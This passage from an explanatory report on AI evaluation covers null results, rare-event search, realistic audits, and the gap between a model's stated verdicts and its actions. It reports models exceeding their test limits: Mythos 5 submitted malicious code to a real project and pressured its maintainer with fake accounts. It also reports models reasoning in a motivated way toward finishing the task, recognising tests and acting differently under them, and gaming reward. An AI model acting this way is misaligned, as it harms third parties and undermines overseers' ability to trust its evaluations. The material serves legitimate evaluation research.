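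Newer methods estimate the probability of rare events by working towards them in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting. In the hospital example, this method would draw cases at random, keep the tenth with the largest gaps between the assistant and the surrogate, and generate new cases distributed like a random sample of all cases with gaps at least that large. If a tenth of the new cases pass a higher threshold, and the same happens in two more rounds, then about 0.1⁴ of all cases, or 1 in 10,000, pass the final threshold. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that concentrates sampling on partly written texts that look likely to lead to the rare event, and weights each text so that the estimated probability remains correct on average.

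Unlike an ordinary steered search, these methods record how much they favour extreme cases, so they can estimate a rate, though the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate's scores.

### How much reassurance a null result can give

Recent reports on AI safety give reasons to be cautious about null results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems, such as an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so testing before release is not enough to find them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red teaming effective at finding vulnerabilities but says red teams sometimes miss them.

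*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives good evidence for this caution. Huang examined 456 recorded conversations in which an AI agent handled telephone customers' problems. The benchmark's own check failed 231 of them. Three further methods, which checked such things as whether the agent had broken a rule while reaching the right result, flagged 176 of the other 225. A flag doesn't prove that something went wrong, but passing the benchmark's check was clearly weak evidence that a conversation would pass the others. Huang adds that the lack of flags on the remaining 49 conversations is not evidence of compliance.

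Kaur accepts that many evaluations claim too much but rejects the conclusion that null results are close to worthless. After disasters such as thalidomide, medical regulators kept using trials but began to require that they be large enough to support the claims made from them. Kaur argues that AI evaluators can do the same, because they can calculate the failure rate above which a null result is informative.

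The table shows how many independent clean cases it takes to make a given rate of disagreement ten times less likely relative to half that rate. The panel's time is based on ten minutes a case.

| Rate of disagreement | Clean cases needed | Panel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 76 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 767 hours |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 7,675 hours |

The hospital could afford the first of these but probably not the last. To find disagreements that occur once in 10,000 queries, it would need a search method that has performed well on positive controls, rather than a larger random sample.

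Kaur also calculates that with 520 prompts, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. It carries 1.4 times as many bits for distinguishing a rate of 1% from half that rate. But a rate of 1% would produce about five failures and half that rate two or three, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. It favours the higher rate, yet is weaker evidence than a clean result, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A confirmed disagreement also settles whether any exist, which no number of clean samples can do.

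The two positions are compatible. Caution is right when nobody knows *q*₁ and *q*₀ for a null result, as is the case for most published ones. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found that none reported how much related results depended on one another. Kaur's argument applies once investigators have measured the necessary rates, but it is still unclear whether they can measure them for natural disagreements. Kaur concedes that treating a planted model as a stand-in for a real one is an assumption, and that *q*₀ is harder to estimate than *q*₁.

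### A specimen report

A report of only "no value disagreements found" would leave out nearly everything a reader needs to judge the result. Kaur proposes a template that includes the unit of trial, the number of trials, the detection rates and the strongest claim they support. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) similarly reports the smallest difference that each of six comparisons with null results could reliably have detected. These ranged from 17 to 23 percentage points, so the paper warns against treating the null results as proof that nothing differed. Huang sorts claims into those the evidence establishes, those it addresses but does not establish, and those it does not address.

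The report below combines these ideas. All of its figures are invented, and the control results are the ones from the planting example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2 of the assistant, with the hospital's current instructions |
| Overseers | 20 panel members, who judged each case alone and again a week later |
| Question | Is it permissible for the clinician to break this patient's confidence? |
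| What counts | Excess disagreement of at least 50 points that remains after all five checks |
| Random sample | 300 of last year's queries, ten from each of 30 wards. The panel judged them all and found no value disagreements. |
| Limit on the rate | 1.0% with 95% confidence if the queries are independent, or 1.4% if results within a ward have a correlation of 0.1 |
| Smallest rate the sample had an 80% chance of detecting | 0.54%, if the queries are independent |
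| Adversarial search | One campaign with 5,000 generated cases. The panel judged the 60 with the largest predicted gaps and found no value disagreements. It was undecided on 12. |
| Number of trials in the search | One |
| Blind controls | Searchers found 18 of 20 broad planted disagreements and 6 of 20 narrow ones, with 2 false alarms in 20 harmless copies. |
| Evidence against a broad disagreement | The odds fall by a factor of 9 (3.17 bits), or about 2 on a pessimistic reading of the controls. |
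| Evidence against a narrow disagreement | The odds fall by a factor of 1.3 (0.36 bits), or possibly not at all. |
| Established, with 95% confidence | On queries like last year's, the assistant and the panel have value disagreements less than 1.4% of the time, if the correlation within wards is no more than 0.1. |
| Addressed but not established | The assistant has no broad disagreement with the panel about confidentiality. It has no narrow one. |
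| Not addressed | Threats to more than 10,000 people, 140 cases that the generator refused to write, and whether the assistant acts on its verdicts or recognises tests |
| When to repeat | After any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the law |

Readers can combine these entries with their own expectations. A manager who initially saw a 20% chance that the assistant broadly disagreed with the panel should now put it at about 3%, or 10% on the pessimistic reading. For a narrow disagreement, the same initial estimate would fall only to about 16%.

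## Stated verdicts, actions, and tests the system recognises

The specimen report lists two questions the hospital's tests did not address: whether the assistant acts on its verdicts, and whether it recognises tests. Either could make its agreement with the panel misleading. An assistant might call a disclosure wrong when asked but still make that disclosure during a task. It might also give the panel's answer only when a case looks like an exam question.

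### When a model acts against its own verdict

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

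*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed the incident in a simulator to compare the model's actions with its statements about them. AISI stopped the record just before the model submitted the code and condensed it into a summary, as the original test did whenever the record grew too long. It then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After reading the summary, some copies of the model carried on with the task, while others answered direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

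With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16 statements, every copy that resumed the task continued the attack. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, 3 of 25 copies still did. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's separate replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

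Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

One possible explanation is that the model was mistaken about the facts. In the original run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, and a model can consistently oppose attacks on real people while attacking someone it believes is simulated. But its reasons were often bad. It frequently argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and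 colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably directed at finishing the task.

Another possibility is that the model never considered the question. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The researchers suggest that training that works for direct questions may carry over poorly to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. Their evidence comes entirely from hacking challenges, so it doesn't show how often a hospital assistant would behave this way.

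Comparing verdicts would miss the problem, because the model's stated verdict matched the one its overseers would have given. Counting actions alone can also mislead. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 held back mainly because it judged an attack harmful or outside the task, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles and might well have attacked if they had been smaller.

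### How well value rankings predict behaviour

If verdicts reflect stable priorities, a list of those priorities should predict what a system does in new situations. In the Alignment Forum post *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim tested this with 43,960 questions from Zhang and colleagues' study of value conflicts. Tim used the scores for each answer to compare two values per question, then ranked all 3,302 values for each model.

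The ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of chess ratings. Each value has a strength *θ*, and the probability that value A beats value B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*_A − *θ*_B))).

An extra term allows for questions whose wording favours one side. Tim fitted the model to 90% of the questions and used it to predict the winners in the other 10%, repeating this with 50 random splits. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Some AI models therefore had priorities that carried over to new questions of the same kind, while a ranking was a weak predictor of the others' choices.

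In the next, harder test, Tim gave Petri's auditor 20 pairs of values and had it hold longer conversations with four models, four times for each pair. The rankings predicted the winning value more often than chance, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini, whose preferences were weaker. GPT-4.1-mini's strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differed by 1.73, which implies that dramatic craft should win 85% of the time. For Grok 4 the difference was 7.10, which implies 99.9%. Tim had chosen pairs with large predicted differences, so the result probably overstates the method's accuracy. Predictions about which of two models would favour a value more strongly worked for some pairs of models and failed for others.

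The rankings did not help predict refusals. Tim wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then reworded them to appeal to values that each model ranked highly, but this had no overall effect on how often the models refused. Tim suggests that training may instil something like firm rules, which override other values. With so few requests, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its result is still a reason not to infer an assistant's conduct from its general priorities. A hospital assistant might rank family welfare above privacy in hundreds of questions and still refuse to open a relative's record, or rank privacy higher and open it.

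### Testing verdicts and actions on the same case

Asking for verdicts is enough when the system only gives advice, provided that investigators also ask questions the way users do. If a clinician asks whether to write to the patient's sister, the assistant's answer is the conduct that matters. Verdicts are also the practical choice for searching thousands of cases. But if the assistant can send letters or open records by itself, the hospital has to test what it does, particularly in long tasks where following a rule would keep it from finishing.

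The two kinds of test are most informative when they share a case. Suppose the hospital asks the assistant to send 40 screening invitations by the end of the day. One patient's record says that they refused any contact with their brother, whose risk is trivial, and the panel considers a letter to him wrong. Investigators could proceed as follows:

1. They run the task with simulated software until the assistant has read that record, then save the conversation.
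2. They let 20 copies continue from this point and count how many send the letter.
3. They ask 20 other copies, from the same point, whether sending it is permissible.
4. They describe the same facts in 20 fresh conversations and ask the standard question.

Separate copies matter because an assistant that has just called the letter wrong may hold back to stay consistent. The fresh conversations show whether the task has changed the verdict. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

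| Assistant's verdict | Assistant's action | What investigators should check next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Doesn't send the letter | Whether it held back because of the refusal or because, for example, the brother's address was missing |
| Wrong | Sends the letter | Whether it overlooked the refusal, took the patient for a fiction or put the task first |
| Permissible | Doesn't send the letter | Which rule or obstacle stopped it, and whether that will always be there |
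| Permissible | Sends the letter | Whether the difference from the panel survives the five checks for a value disagreement |

The panel needs to judge this case only once. The extra work is in building the simulated task, so the hospital could search with verdicts first and build tasks for a sample of the results. That sample should include cases where the verdicts agree, since the system may still act differently from its stated verdict in any of them.

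### When the system takes a case for a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It is *stated* if it appears in the model's written reasoning or answer, and *unstated* otherwise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes recognising a test and saying so from acting on that recognition, and only acting on it directly changes the test's result.

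Studies disagree about how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. If the hospital's assistant gives the panel's answers whenever it recognises a test, the search will miss real disagreements, and finding none will be weaker evidence that none exist.

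A question's format can suggest to a model that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues found that an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-27B, described the prompt as a test question in its reasoning for 34.5% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam and 7.5% of messages from real users. The hospital's standard question has a fixed list of verdicts, which makes answers easy to compare but probably also makes the question look more like the exam. The system may therefore recognise the test more easily.

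Models also mistake real situations for tests. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of the exercise. OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of traffic from its internal use contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when the model says that nothing is real. Such misconduct may recur whenever the model mistakes real use for a test, although good conduct in a test the model recognises is only weak evidence.

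### Making audits more realistic

For Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic tried two ways of making audits look less like tests. The first was a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The second was revising the seed instructions by hand. The researchers added specific names and places, removed phrases implying that nobody was watching, and had opportunities for misconduct appear later and less obviously. They rebuilt a few scenarios completely.

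The results cover ten target models, two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative fall in stated awareness of being tested was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. A 47.3% fall would mean that a model that had mentioned a test in 20 of 100 audits now did so in about 11. If the two methods worked independently, the combined fall would be about 51%, so they seem to remove mostly different clues. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much.

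The drawback was that some targets overlooked the subtler opportunities. In the hospital case, an assistant that never notices the promise of silence on page nine of a record will appear to agree with a panel that approves the letter. Asking the assistant to restate the facts afterwards would show which runs to exclude.

More computing power can make audits more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had Petri's auditor write four versions of every action. A copy of the target model criticised each version, the auditor rewrote it twice, and another copy chose the version that looked most like real use. The researchers measured realism by showing the target an audit and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about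 half the time.

| Target | Ordinary audit wins | Refined audit wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The targets could still usually pick out the audit. Running the target inside real coding software also raised Sonnet 4.6's rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets stayed at 3% or below. A purpose-built setting may do better. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a simulated environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. The scenarios varied the activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. This result is encouraging, but it concerns finished records and doesn't rule out suspicion during a run. Souly lists evaluation awareness among the limitations.

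### Why extreme cases look like tests

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clue that can make a system suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven clues, such as a software tool that returns inconsistent results, are faults that investigators can fix. Task-driven clues, such as unusual authority, secret information or contradictory goals, come from the scenario itself, so removing them changes what the case tests.

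Rarity is a task-driven clue that no amount of good writing can remove. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's conversations are tests. If ordinary questions about confidentiality are equally common in tests and in real use, a question of this kind has a 1% chance of being a test. Now suppose that a patient planning to release a pathogen appears in one test in 100 but in only one real conversation in a million. The odds that such a conversation is a test are

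(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 101 to 1,

or about 99%. An assistant that reasons well would suspect a test even if every detail were perfect. The same applies to the upper steps of an escalation ladder. Wider coverage of extreme cases therefore tends to make a search less realistic, and insisting on realism tends to narrow its coverage.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the more realistic their audits became, the less closely the audits matched their instructions. Ordinary audits could make GPT-5.5 take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, by combining documented wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down and nobody to consult. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Its score for worrying behaviour fell, partly because the test had changed.

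Sonnet 4.6's score rose. It had refused harmful requests in the blunt audits but went along with similar harms when the auditor placed them inside routine work, often after its own reasoning had flagged the problem. A search limited to dramatic cases would have missed this gap between verdict and action.

The hospital needs both kinds of case and should report them separately. When it escalates a case, it can record how often the assistant mentions a test at each step. If this happens in 2% of conversations about ten patients and 60% of those about 10,000, agreement at 10,000 is much weaker evidence, and the hospital can look for a less dramatic case that raises the same moral question. A disagreement at 10,000 still deserves the panel's attention.

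### Cases drawn from real use

Investigators can start from real conversations instead of imitating them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, with identifying information removed, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models. Evaluation awareness was close to its level in real use and far lower than in traditional tests.

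The method also predicted how misconduct would change after release. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating known as calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in software tools.

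A hospital could do the same with last year's queries, if patient privacy allows it. But real conversations contain few extreme cases, and Williams and colleagues say traditional stress tests remain crucial for rare risks. One compromise is to change a single fact in a real conversation, such as by adding a promise or changing the number of relatives from one to four. The altered case keeps the clinician's abbreviations, digressions and half-finished sentences. The system may still recognise it as a test more easily than the original, since the evidence of low awareness comes from unaltered conversations.

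### Comparing stated and unstated awareness

A fall in stated awareness can mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of the tests it recognises. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's results for two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so in 2.3%. But when AISI asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, correct identification rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. If AISI had counted only unprompted mentions, the newer model would have seemed worse at recognising tests.

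The hospital can make the same comparison by reading the assistant's reasoning, if it has access, and then asking an open question about the purpose of the conversation. Neither figure is the true rate of suspicion, because a system may suspect a test without saying so, and the later question may itself prompt the suspicion. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its alignment in 2% of runs, but identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked. Newer Claude models showed much more awareness and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

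### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention one. The simplest tool for checking this is a linear probe, which finds a direction in that activity that separates tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models. The usual score for a probe is AUC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. In every model, the probe for at least one layer scored above 0.7. But the probes' readings barely correlated with the models' answers about being tested, with absolute values below 0.19. The probes might detect recognition that doesn't appear in the output, or only stylistic differences between benchmarks and chat.

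Researchers need a way to tell when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66. The best reading from the Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into likely words, reached 0.72. Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, reached 0.63. None of the tools was reliable across all four sets.

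The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared on almost every multiple-choice exam question but on only 5% of the harmful requests, although the original model's output had mentioned suspicious intent in 14% of them. Moral cases may arouse suspicion more through their content than their format, and this experiment provides little evidence of how well the tools detect that kind of suspicion.

Investigators can also alter the internal activity to push a model towards treating a prompt as real use, then ask for the verdict again. If the assistant now opposes a letter it had approved, its first answer may have depended on recognising the test. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, this kind of steering cut the sign from 11.7% to 0.2% on one set of prompts, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on exam questions. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make models produce empty or degenerate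 answers, so a changed verdict might come from damage to the model. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, and a hospital using a commercial assistant would have to get that access from the developer.
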